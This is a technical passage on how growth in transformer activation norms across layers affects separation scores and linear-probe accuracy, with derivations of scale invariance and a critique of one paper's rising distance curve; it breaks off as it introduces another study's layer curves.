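# Comparing separation scores across transformer layers when activation norms grow with depth

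## How activations grow with depth, and what a separation score measures

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes one vector per token through a stack of layers. These vectors are the model's activations, or hidden states. To find where in the stack a model distinguishes two kinds of text, such as true and false statements or positive and negative reviews, researchers run labelled examples of both through the model and record the activations at every layer. They then compute a separation score for each layer, which measures how far apart the two groups of activations lie. Plotting the score against layer number gives a layer curve. People use layer curves to pick the layer from which to extract a direction for a concept, to choose where to intervene on a model, and to argue about when a concept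 forms during the computation.

Separation scores at layer 10 and layer 30 are often not on the same scale, because in most language models the activation vectors get longer from layer to layer. If every vector triples in length, the distance between any two groups of vectors also triples, even though the categories are no easier to tell apart. A rising score can therefore mean that the categories moved apart relative to the vectors' length, or only that the vectors got longer.

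*CLUE* (2025) describes a method for telling a language model's successful answers from its failures by their hidden states. The method averages differences between activations separately over successes and failures, then measures the Euclidean distance between the two averages at each layer. The distance rises with depth and typically peaks in the final layers, which the paper interprets as a sign of stronger correctness signals there. That may well be right, because two-dimensional projections in the same paper show the classes overlapping in shallow layers and forming compact clusters in the last ones, and overlap in a plot does not depend on the units of the axes. But the distance curve alone adds little evidence, since growth in activation scale would produce the same upward trend.

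### Why the vectors get longer

The residual stream is the running vector for each token, to which every part of the network adds its output. Each layer has two such parts, or sublayers: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each token separately. Write $h_l$ for the stream at step $l$ and $f_l$ for the sublayer that acts there. In a "pre-norm" model the update is

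$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)).$$

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) spells this out for the Qwen-2.5 family. Attention receives a normalized copy of the stream and its output goes back into the stream; the MLP then does the same with the result; and after the last layer one more normalization precedes the output probabilities. Norm stands for one of two operations on a single vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates:

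$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \beta, \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{rms}(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_j x_j^2} = \frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\sqrt d}.$$

Here $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the coordinates of $x$, $\gamma$ (the gain) and $\beta$ (the bias) are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. In practice, a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Ignoring that constant, multiplying $x$ by a positive number doesn't change either output.

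So the sublayer gets an input of standard size, but the normalization never touches $h_l$ itself, which travels on at whatever length it has reached. The squared norm (the norm is the Euclidean length) changes by

$$\lVert h_{l+1}\rVert^2 = \lVert h_l\rVert^2 + 2\,h_l\cdot f_l + \lVert f_l\rVert^2.$$

The last term is never negative, so a sublayer can shorten the stream only if its output points against it. If the outputs are roughly orthogonal to the stream, each sublayer increases the squared norm by about $\lVert f_l\rVert^2$.

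Ruibin Xiong and colleagues bounded this growth in 2020 for an untrained network with random weights. Their bound, restated in *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024), puts the expected squared norm after $L$ layers between $(1 + L/2)d$ and $(1 + 3L/2)d$. At 32 layers that is between 17 and 49 times $d$, so the norm has grown by a factor of about 4 to 7 from its starting value of roughly $\sqrt d$. The variance of the activations grows linearly with depth, and the norm grows as the square root of depth. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives the same linear growth and traces it to the addition at each layer. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) finds it even when a tanh-like function replaces LayerNorm. This fits, because the addition makes the stream grow whatever happens to the sublayer's input.

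The original 2017 transformer was a "post-norm" model, which normalizes the stream after each addition, so $h_{l+1} = \mathrm{Norm}(h_l + f_l(h_l))$. This returns the stream to a standard size after every update, up to the learned gain and bias, but it makes training harder. *Transformers Get Stable* shows that gradients in post-norm models grow or decay exponentially with the number of layers, and *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) notes that most language models now use pre-norm by default. Some models called post-norm use a different update. In *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) list the OLMo 2 models as post-norm, but add in a footnote that these compute $h + \mathrm{Norm}(f(h))$, with the normalization inside the branch. That limits the size of each addition but still lets the sum grow. "Peri-norm" models such as Gemma 2, which normalize both the input and the output of each sublayer,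 also let the sum grow. Whether a given model's stream can grow therefore has to be checked from its update formula rather than its label.

### How much they grow in trained models

*Peri-LN* (2025) tracked the variance of hidden states from initialization through training. The variance stays roughly constant with depth in post-norm models. In pre-norm models, it grows linearly at initialization, but this growth can become exponential once training has amplified the sublayers' outputs.

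By 2023, interpretability researchers had noticed that activation norms grow exponentially with depth. In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, they found that the norm of a typical token's vector rises by a factor of about 1.045 per layer between layers 5 and 41, which compounds to nearly fivefold. This is slightly odd because a sublayer in a pre-norm model receives no information about the length of the stream, so it can't scale its output to match. The weights of later layers have to produce larger outputs instead. They seem to do so in GPT-2 XL, where the norms of the attention weights rise at about the same rate as the attention outputs. The outputs of the MLPs in layers 30 to 43 also grow exponentially with depth, even for random inputs of a fixed size.

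Why training produces such weights is still largely a matter of conjecture. The 2023 proposal was that it is easier to outweigh old material in the residual stream than to delete it. To cancel a vector $v$, a sublayer must add $-v$ at the right length, but normalization removes that length from its input. The sublayer doesn't need the length to add new material a few percent larger than the old, and after enough layers the old material makes up little of the stream. However, the norm falls over some stretches of layers in several EleutherAI models, so some cancellation evidently does occur, which counts against a strong version of the proposal.

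Srivastava and Kanan propose instead that the growth reflects a code for depth. They examined the gain vectors $\gamma$ of 16 pretrained models from nine families. In LLaMA-2 7B, the gains ahead of the MLPs increase almost monotonically with depth and rotate through about 143 degrees from the first layer to the last, so one could read the layer index from the gain. Most of the other models show some version of this pattern in their MLP gains, but Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 7B don't. The gains ahead of attention mostly don't show it either. Because this evidence comes from weights, it doesn't show how fast the activations of those 16 models grow, and the step from gains to the residual stream is an interpretation.

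They did measure the stream in models they trained themselves, with 368 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Their method replaces the separate gains with a single schedule over depth. At 1.3 billion parameters, it gives the stream 4 times the variance of an ordinary pre-norm model, or twice the norm. On a peri-norm design, it gives the stream 94 times the variance of the baseline, or almost 10 times the norm. The prediction loss went down in both cases. Two models of the same size can evidently do the same job at very different scales, so a distance in raw units probably doesn't mean the same thing in both.

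Direct measurements on widely used models also show norms growing with depth. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports that the mean norm grows by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama over five layers, which were deliberately chosen to exclude the final ones. At each of the five layers, the norm in GPT-J and Pythia is also between 4.8 and 20.1 times the norm in Llama. The theory in Dhor and Chen's *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) would ideally use one distribution of activations for all depths, but it gives each layer its own because the norms grow with depth. In the controlled experiments of *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026), which hold the model's width fixed, the variance at the last layer increases with the number of layers. Because of these differences, no single correction factor works for every model.

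The stream's length affects the next sublayer very little, because the forward computation in a pre-norm model depends far more on the stream's direction than on its scale (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026, *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*). Scale does matter during training, since the gradient that passes back through the normalization shrinks in proportion to 1/rms. Length also has a slower effect as updates are added to the stream. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) observes that the same update can rotate a short stream substantially but barely move a long one. Men and colleagues use this effect to explain why the input and output of deep layers are so similar. At initialization, the stream grows as $\sqrt L$ while each sublayer's output stays bounded, so the cosine between successive states approaches 1. Their derivation covers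 only random weights, but they find the same high similarity in trained models. The length of late-layer vectors thus partly reflects how much has accumulated, and it also helps explain why later additions change the direction less.

### A common factor, uneven tokens, uneven dimensions

So far, "scale" has meant one number per layer. In the simplest case, every activation at layer $l$ is multiplied by the same factor $c_l$. The averages above are estimates of how this factor changes with depth. Activations in a real residual stream differ from this simple case in two ways.

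Activations at the same layer can differ in norm, so activation $i$ has its own factor $c_i$. How much they differ depends on which tokens one collects. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) ran 40 prompts through each of seven models and found that norms within a layer vary little, with a coefficient of variation (standard deviation over mean) of 0.023 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.025 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The paper attributes this partly to the normalization layers, which it says constrain the norm of the residual stream. In a pre-norm model, however, they constrain only the copy that enters the sublayer. The mean norm can still grow from layer to layer even when norms within each layer vary little.

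Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, found a very different pattern at the first token, where the norm spikes to 310 times the usual size at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B and to 11 times at layer 7 of Gemma-3-12B. The two findings are consistent if the extreme norms occur at the first token and the prompt measurements exclude it. Averaging activations over a whole passage therefore poses a different problem from taking only the last token. In an average over 300 tokens, one vector 310 times as long as each of the others outweighs the other 299 combined.

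Dimensions can also differ in scale. Coordinate $j$ of every activation may have its own scale factor, and a few coordinates may account for most of the variance. An outlier dimension (some papers say "rogue dimension") is a coordinate whose mean or variance across the examples is far larger than that of the others. A massive activation is a single extremely large value, found in a few coordinates of a few tokens, often the first token. The usual criterion, which McClendon and colleagues quote from 2024 work, is a magnitude above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. Such values account for most of the first token's spike in norm, so uneven tokens and uneven dimensions often occur together. They still need different remedies, because dividing a token's vector by its length doesn't change the proportions between its coordinates.

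### The scores

Take two classes, A and B, with $n$ activations each at some layer. Let $m_A$ and $m_B$ be the class means and $\Sigma_A$ and $\Sigma_B$ the covariance matrices within each class. The raw centroid distance is

$$D = \lVert m_A - m_B\rVert,$$

the plain Euclidean distance between the two averages, in whatever units the layer happens to have. This is the quantity that *CLUE* plots.

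Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, calls raw centroid distance misleading when the spread of the clusters varies across layers, and divides by that spread:

$$S = \frac{\lVert m_A - m_B\rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_A + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_B\right)}}.$$

The trace (tr) of a covariance matrix is the sum of the coordinates' variances, so this scaled centroid distance expresses the gap between the classes in multiples of an activation's typical distance from its own class mean. Henry computes it for seven concepts in 35 models. He says he divides by the spread because early layers tend to be diffuse and high in variance. That seems to conflict with the measurements above, where absolute variance increases with depth, but he may mean spread relative to the gap. Either way, the division adjusts for differences in spread between layers.

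A close relative is the trace Fisher ratio. It uses two scatter matrices, one for the variation of activations around their class means and one for the variation of the class means around the overall mean $m$:

$$S_w = \sum_{c}\sum_{i \in c}(h_i - m_c)(h_i - m_c)^\top, \qquad S_b = \sum_c n_c\,(m_c - m)(m_c - m)^\top, \qquad J = \frac{\mathrm{tr}\,S_b}{\mathrm{tr}\,S_w}.$$

$J$ is the variation between classes divided by the variation within them. For two classes of equal size, $J = S^2/4$ (with covariances that divide by $n$), so the two scores rise, fall and peak at the same layers. Unlike $S$, $J$ extends to any number of classes.

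The silhouette looks at individual examples. For activation $i$, let $a_i$ be its mean distance to the other members of its own class and $b_i$ its mean distance to the members of the nearest other class. Then

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)},$$

and the score is the average of $s_i$ over all examples. It lies between −1 and 1, and a high value means that examples sit much closer to their own class than to any other.

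Scaled centroid distance, the trace Fisher ratio and the silhouette all divide a distance by a distance, or a square by a square, so this report calls them ratio scores. They share the weakness of counting spread equally in every direction. Henry acknowledges that his own score, $S$, is not Fisher's criterion, that two layers with equal $S$ can differ in how well the best possible classifier would do, and that a few rogue dimensions can dominate the trace. For example, if one coordinate has an enormous variance unrelated to the categories, it inflates the denominator and lowers $S$, even though a classifier could ignore that coordinate.

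The Mahalanobis distance deals with this by measuring the gap in units of the spread along the relevant directions:

$$M = \sqrt{(m_A - m_B)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(m_A - m_B)}, \qquad \Sigma = \tfrac12(\Sigma_A + \Sigma_B).$$

Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to a gap between the classes along directions in which they vary less. So does Fisher's criterion, which *Concept-based Explanations for Out-Of-Distribution Detectors* (2022) uses in the form $\mathrm{tr}(S_w^{-1}S_b)$. For two classes of equal size, this is $M^2/4$, just as $J = S^2/4$. One of Henry's examples has 250 contrastive pairs in Pythia-1.4B, a model with 2,048 dimensions. With 500 activations and two estimated means, $\Sigma$ has rank 498 at most, so it can't be inverted without regularization. He leaves Mahalanobis distance aside for this sort of reason.

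Cosine-based separation discards length altogether and compares angles. With $\cos(u,v) = u\cdot v/(\lVert u\rVert\lVert v\rVert)$, one version is

$$C = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_i \left[\cos(h_i, m_{\mathrm{own}}) - \cos(h_i, m_{\mathrm{other}})\right],$$

which is large when activations point towards their own class mean and away from the other. The angles are angles at the origin, so a large component that all activations share pushes every cosine towards 1 and squeezes the differences.

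Last comes linear-probe accuracy. Researchers train a linear classifier on part of the activations at one layer and report the share of held-out examples that it gets right:

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{test}}}\sum_{i \in \text{test}} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\mathrm{sign}(w^\top h_i + b) = y_i\right],$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the learned weights and offset, $y_i$ is the label, +1 or −1, and the bracket counts 1 when the prediction is correct. The score tells whether some flat boundary separates the classes, and nothing about how wide the gap is. Once the accuracy nears 100% the curve goes flat, whatever the classes do afterwards.

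A probe and a distance can therefore disagree even when vector length plays no role. In *When Does Depth Help?*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) report an example from TabPFN-3, a transformer for tabular data with 24 layers of the kind they study. They take the cosine between each query and the mean vector of every class, and use the margin between the two highest cosines as their score: $\Delta_i = s_{i,(1)} - s_{i,(2)}$. The margin measures how clearly one class stands out, whether or not it is the correct one, so they track the rank of the correct class separately. Over 105 datasets with more than two classes, the margins stay small through the early and middle layers and widen mostly near the output, while a linear probe already predicts the class well at layer 2. Cosines don't depend on length, so longer vectors alone can't explain the late widening. Someone who plotted only the probe's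 accuracy would place the decisive layers near the input, whereas the margins would place them near the output. These results don't establish whether a language model would show the same gap.

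## What growth in scale alone does to each score

Suppose we multiply every activation at a layer by a positive constant $c$. The angles between activations stay the same, and any flat boundary that separated the classes still separates them once its distance from the origin is also multiplied by $c$. A score that changes under this operation depends on scale.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a transformer with such a factor built in. Its designers divide the sum of the first $n$ sublayer outputs $h_t$ by $\sqrt n$ to keep the stream $x_n$ at roughly the same size throughout, which turns each update into a weighted sum:

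$$x_n = \sqrt{\tfrac{n-1}{n}}\;x_{n-1} + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\,h_n.$$

Because the sublayers receive only normalized copies of the stream, removing the division from the trained model would leave every sublayer's output almost exactly the same. After 96 sublayers, the stream's norm and the raw centroid distance would both be 9.8 times as large, but the model would make the same predictions.

### One factor for the whole layer

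Replacing each $h_i$ by $c\,h_i$ turns the class means into $c\,m_A$ and $c\,m_B$ and the covariance matrices into $c^2\Sigma_A$ and $c^2\Sigma_B$. The raw centroid distance becomes

$$D' = \lVert c\,m_A - c\,m_B\rVert = c\,D.$$

In the scaled centroid distance, the same $c$ appears above and below the line:

$$S' = \frac{c\,\lVert m_A - m_B\rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(c^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_A + c^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_B\right)}} = S.$$

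The other ratio scores work the same way. Both traces in the Fisher ratio gain a factor of $c^2$, and both distances in the silhouette gain a factor of $c$. Cosines don't change either, since $\cos(cu, cv) = c^2\,u\cdot v/(c\lVert u\rVert\, c\lVert v\rVert) = \cos(u,v)$. For the Mahalanobis distance, with $\Delta = m_A - m_B$,

$$M'^2 = (c\Delta)^\top (c^2\Sigma)^{-1}(c\Delta) = \Delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta = M^2.$$

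This last result requires an invertible covariance matrix. With few examples, people often add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the matrix's diagonal, which makes the score depend on scale again. Multiplying the activations by $c$ then changes the score exactly as replacing $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon/c^2$ would. Setting $\varepsilon$ to a fixed fraction of the average variance at each layer removes this dependence.

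A linear probe with no penalty on its weights can absorb the factor by dividing the weights by $c$. Most probes do have a penalty, usually an L2 penalty, which adds $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the loss $\ell$ to keep the weights small. On the scaled activations, training minimizes

$$\frac1N\sum_i \ell\left(y_i,\; w\cdot(c\,h_i) + b\right) + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

Writing $v = c\,w$ gives

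$$\frac1N\sum_i \ell\left(y_i,\; v\cdot h_i + b\right) + \frac{\lambda}{c^2}\lVert v\rVert^2 ,$$

which is the same problem on the original activations with the penalty divided by $c^2$.

### The other transformations

Between layers, activations can change in ways other than being multiplied by a common factor. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023), a paper on comparing the representations of two networks, defines a measure as invariant to rotation (including reflection), common scaling or a shift of origin if its value is the same before and after that change. The same definitions work for a separation score at one layer.

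| Score | Common factor | Shift of origin | Rotation | Rescaling of single dimensions | Any invertible linear map | Token-by-token rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw centroid distance | no (times $c$) | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Scaled centroid distance, trace Fisher ratio, silhouette | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Cosine-based separation | yes | no | yes | no | no | only if the class means average unit-length vectors |
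| Mahalanobis distance, nothing added to $\Sigma$ | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Probe accuracy, no penalty | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Probe accuracy, fixed L2 penalty | no (penalty divided by $c^2$) | yes, if the offset $b$ carries no penalty | yes | no | no | no |

"Yes" means the score does not change. A shift adds one vector to every activation, which moves both class means equally and leaves the covariances alone, and a probe compensates through its offset. Rotations preserve lengths and angles, so they change none of the scores. For an invertible matrix $A$, the Mahalanobis distance becomes $(A\Delta)^\top(A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1}(A\Delta)$, and the $A$'s cancel.

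A mathematical fact explains the pattern of yeses in the fourth and fifth columns. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) points out that a measure invariant to both rotation and rescaling of single features is invariant to every invertible linear map, because a rotation, a rescaling and another rotation can together produce any such map. A score that ignores both unequal variance across dimensions and the choice of axes must therefore also ignore the relative size of all directions.

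Researchers disagree about whether a score should be invariant to every invertible linear map. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) gives the argument in favour, which is that a following linear layer could undo any such map, so the map needn't change what the network does. Kornblith and colleagues object that the large directions in a representation carry information. Networks trained from different random starting points develop similar large principal components, and a score with this invariance treats those the same as the tiny ones. Both sides can accept the much weaker requirement that multiplying all activations by a common factor leaves the score unchanged.

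### Growth of 4.5% per layer

If GPT-2 XL's growth factor of about 1.045 per layer held for all 48 layers, and all activations grew together, then

$$c = 1.045^{48} \approx 8.3, \qquad c^2 \approx 68 .$$

If activations grew in scale with no change in geometry, the raw centroid distance would increase by a factor of 8.3 from the first layer to the last. Ratio scores, cosines and the Mahalanobis distance would stay constant. A probe with the same nominal penalty at every layer would have an effective penalty about 68 times smaller at the last layer than at the first.

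The last point of the curve can also mislead, because the last hidden state returned by Hugging Face's widely used software library already includes the model's final normalization. Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* and use the stream just before that step instead. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) leaves the last layer out of most of its plots for the same reason. If a raw distance climbs for 47 layers and then drops, the drop may come only from the final normalization.

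### What a drifting penalty does to a probe

Ridge regression, the version of the probe with squared error as its loss, shows the effect most clearly. Along a principal direction of the activations with variance $s^2$, the penalty leaves a fraction

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + \lambda}$$

of the weight that an unpenalized fit would give. Take $\lambda = 1$ and a direction with variance 0.05. At the first layer, the probe keeps 4.8% of the weight. After growth by 8.3, the variance is 3.4 and the probe keeps 77%. Directions with large variance keep nearly all of their weight at both layers, so the probe's direction changes along with its length.

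A weaker penalty can raise accuracy by letting the probe use class differences that lie along low-variance directions, or lower it if those directions hold only chance correlations with the labels. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show theoretically that unregularized least-squares probes amplify low-variance directions with spurious correlations to the target. In a toy transformer and in Llama-2-7B, they varied the penalty and tested whether intervening on the probe's direction had the expected effect on the model. The effect matched expectations better as the penalty grew, up to a point, and then the match got worse. So a layer curve made with one nominal penalty may compare a good setting at one depth with a poor one at another. This matters even more when the direction will be used for steering than when only the accuracy is of interest.

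The strength of the ridge penalty can change a probe's accuracy substantially even at a single layer, where depth doesn't vary. Shaffy and colleagues asked a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to count how often a token occurs in a sequence of 256, and trained ridge probes to recover the count from the residual stream after the first transformer block. With no penalty, the probes got 63.3% of held-out counts exactly right. A weak penalty raised this to 67.1%. Strong penalties lowered it to below 50%, because neighbouring counts lie close together and a probe needs large weights to tell them apart.

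Setting the penalty in proportion to the largest eigenvalue of each layer's covariance matrix, $\lambda = \lambda_{\mathrm{rel}}\,\lambda_{\max}$, removes the drift caused by scale alone. Multiplying all of a layer's activations by $c$ multiplies this eigenvalue by $c^2$, so $\lambda/c^2$ stays fixed. One weakness is that a single outlier dimension can determine the largest eigenvalue, and therefore the penalty.

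*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses the same penalty setting at all 36 layers of its model but standardizes each dimension first, which also removes any common factor. *RAPTOR* (2026) standardizes too, and picks the penalty by validation separately for each model, layer and concept. Dropping the penalty works poorly for logistic probes. *RAPTOR* explains that when the classes are completely separable, as labelled hidden states often nearly are, the weights can grow without limit while the loss keeps falling. Stopping training early keeps the weights finite but makes the result depend on scale again, because with $v = c\,w$ as before, a gradient step of size $\eta$ on $w$ acts as a step of size $c^2\eta$ on $v$.

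According to *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), most earlier work trained its probes on raw activations. Growth in activation norms may therefore have affected many published curves, though that doesn't make them wrong. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that probe accuracy in a transformer for tabular data jumps by about 0.3 between layers 8 and 9. The jump stayed between 0.29 and 0.32 when the study refitted the probe on 45 datasets at five penalty strengths spanning a factor of 10,000. Making the penalty ten times stronger or weaker than the default changed the average accuracy at any layer by at most 0.012, so a moderate drift in the effective penalty could hardly have produced the jump.

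### Growth by addition

Each transformer sublayer adds its output to the stream, whereas the analysis so far assumed that the stream grows by multiplication. The two are equivalent when each sublayer's output is a multiple of the existing stream, $f_l = a\,h_l$, with the same $a$ for every example, because then $h_{l+1} = (1+a)\,h_l$. Something like this can happen early in training. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* describes a phase in which the layers' outputs point roughly the same way as the original embedding, and the norm grows in proportion to the number of layers.

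At the other extreme, each layer's output is uncorrelated with what is already in the stream. If each output has length 1, the norm after $L$ layers is about $\sqrt L$, and a new layer would need an output of that length to overwrite the stream, as *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) points out. A class difference written only at the start would keep its original length, so it would shrink as $1/\sqrt L$ relative to the stream's norm.

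The class difference shrinks faster relative to the norm when the norm grows exponentially. If the stream starts with norm 100 and grows 5% per layer, its norm is about 432 after 30 layers. Two class means that start 5 apart are still 5 apart if no sublayer adds to or removes the difference, so the difference falls from 5% of the norm to about 1.2%.

Whether that drop is an artifact of scale depends on what the other layers added, and in particular on whether the additions vary along the class direction, the line through the two class means. Suppose that activations within a class vary along this line with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the other directions, and that their total spread (the denominator of $S$) is 20. Suppose also that the class distributions are Gaussian with equal covariance, so the best possible classifier has accuracy $\Phi(M/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative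 normal distribution. At the start, $S = 0.25$, $M = 5$ and the best accuracy is 99.4%. In all four rows below, the norm ends at 432.

| What happened over the 30 layers | $D$ | $D$ relative to norm | $S$ | $M$ | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every activation grew by the same factor | 21.6 | 5% | 0.25 | 5 | 99.4% |
| The layers added the same vector to every example | 5 | 1.2% | 0.25 | 5 | 99.4% |
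| The additions vary between examples, at right angles to the class direction | 5 | 1.2% | 0.012 | 5 | 99.4% |
| The additions vary between examples, equally in all 1,600 dimensions | 5 | 1.2% | 0.012 | 0.47 | 59% |

If the layers added the same vector to every example, the drop in relative size to 1.2% would not indicate how well the classes separate, because the examples would all have moved away from the origin together. Cosine-based separation would still fall by a factor of about 19, since for small angles it is proportional to the square of the relative size.

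If the additions vary at right angles to the class direction, a classifier that uses the correct direction can still separate the classes just as well. The ratio score still falls 20-fold, but I would hesitate to call that fall an artifact, because the category accounts for a smaller share of the variation at that layer. The additions blur the classes only when they vary along the class direction, independently of the label. In that case, every measure except $D$ shows a real loss. A ratio score can't distinguish these two cases, although the best accuracy is 99.4% in the first and 59% in the second.

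Real models fall somewhere between these rows. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averages the activations of each token type (each item of the vocabulary) and tracks how far these averages lie from their common centre. In GPT-2, the centre's distance from the origin grows from 35 to 379 across the layers. The typical distance of a token type from the centre is about 0.8 times the centre's distance from the origin in the early and middle layers, and 0.3 times at the last. The token types' typical distance from the centre therefore grows about fourfold in absolute units, from roughly 28 to 114, but falls by more than half relative to the centre's distance from the origin.

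The size of the additions also changes with depth. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured each layer's contribution relative to the stream in Llama 3.1 70B and found that it drops sharply near the middle of the network and stays much smaller until the last few layers. If the additions in the first half are unrelated to the classes, a relative class difference would therefore shrink mostly in that half.

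### The rising curve in *CLUE*

This matters for *CLUE*, which takes the rise in its distance curve as a sign of stronger correctness signals in deeper layers. For each solution and layer, the method subtracts the hidden state at the start of the reasoning from the one at the end. The curve is based on two averages of these differences, each over 10,000 solutions.

The published procedure does not rescale the activations at any step. The subtraction removes any vector that the start and end states share, so it protects against a shift of origin. It does not remove a scale factor, because $c\,h_{\text{end}} - c\,h_{\text{start}} = c\,(h_{\text{end}} - h_{\text{start}})$, and the distance is multiplied by the same factor. Distances between activations tend to grow with depth whether or not the activations are sorted into classes. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*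 found that the distance from an activation to its nearest neighbours increases over the layers of every language model it examined, and that in the early layers the distance to the 64th neighbour grows by about as much as the distance to the first.

Because the stream is a sum, the distance between the true class means can change only if some sublayer's average output differs between successes and failures. A rise in the curve therefore rules out the case in which later layers add only unrelated material. But a sublayer that merely repeats part of its input can also increase the distance, by adding another copy of a difference already there. The curve can't show whether the difference grew faster than the variation around it, as a stronger signal would require.

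Sampling error adds a further upward push. With $n$ independent examples per class, the expected squared distance between the estimated means is

$$D^2 + \frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_A + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_B}{n},$$

so even two identical classes appear to lie some distance apart, and this distance grows with the spread. At $n = 10{,}000$ it is about 1.4% of the spread. That sounds negligible, but in the last two rows of the table above it comes to about 6, more than the true gap of 5. The floor in *CLUE* is probably higher than 1.4%, because the solutions come from batches of 32 per problem and aren't independent.

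The paper's other evidence that hidden states reflect correctness is better. Its classifier assigns a new solution to the nearer of the two averages. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, it correctly labelled 80.9% of the solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 58.6% for GPT-4o judging the final answers. Since 45% of those solutions were right, calling all of them wrong would have scored 55%. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the classifier's accuracy was 81.1%, but calling every solution right would have scored 79%. Even there, it recognized 89.5% of the correct solutions and 51.3% of the incorrect ones, an average of 70.4%, compared with 50% for chance.

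Reranking compares solutions to the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems can't explain its results. A majority vote among the 16 solutions closest to the success average raised the smaller model's score on the same competition from 56.7% to 70.0%, or four more problems out of 30. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same procedure raised the larger model's score by three points but did not improve the smaller model's.

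None of these results shows which layers carry the signal, because the classifier averages its distances over all layers. Layers with larger distances also count more in that average. If distances grew by 4.5% per layer over 48 layers, the last 12 would supply 47% of the total, compared with 25% if distances were equal. This weighting may help or hurt, but the accuracies are valid either way because they measure how well the classifier works as it stands.

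The two-dimensional projections compare layers, but they show only the two directions of greatest variance. Successes and failures could already be separable in the shallow layers along a lower-variance direction that the plots leave out. The abstract of the later version, *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), claims "measurable geometric differences" between correct and incorrect solutions, which is milder than the "geometrically separable signature" of 2025. It makes no claim about depth.

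Measuring the accuracy of the nearest-average classifier separately at each layer could settle much of the question. Multiplying a new activation and both averages by $c$ doesn't change which average is nearer, so a common scale factor wouldn't change the accuracy at any layer.

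## The case for raw activations with a ratio score

A ratio score already ignores a common scale factor, so there is no obvious need to rescale the activations before computing it. The raw residual stream is also what the model carries forward, and its length determines how far each update can turn it. Token normalization discards the length of each token's vector, per-layer standardization discards the relative size of the dimensions, and whitening discards the relative size of all directions. With few examples, whitening also requires choosing a regularization constant. A ratio score on raw activations needs only two means and two sums of variances per layer, with nothing to train or tune.

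Several papers apply ratio scores to raw activations. Zhang and Rayz (2026), in *From Execution to Education*, asked two 48-layer Qwen3 models to make programming tasks harder or easier, and compared the activations for the two instructions at every layer. Their score is the squared difference of the means divided by the sum of the variances, which they call "a parameter-free measure of linear separability". *Hallucination Basins* (2026) uses the same ratio to compare factual and hallucinated answers. *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs* (2026) chose layer 32 of Qwen3-8B because both the raw distances between class means and the silhouette were high there, though only the silhouette is unaffected by growth in scale.

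### Henry's layer curves

The most developed example is Henry's *The Concept Allocation Zone*, whose second version (August 2026) retracts several claims of the first. It computes a score $S$ at every layer from the raw stream at the final token. $S$ is the distance between the class means divided by the square root of the average within-class trace. The study covers 35 models from eight families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and uses 250 pairs of contrasting texts for each of seven concepts: credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence.

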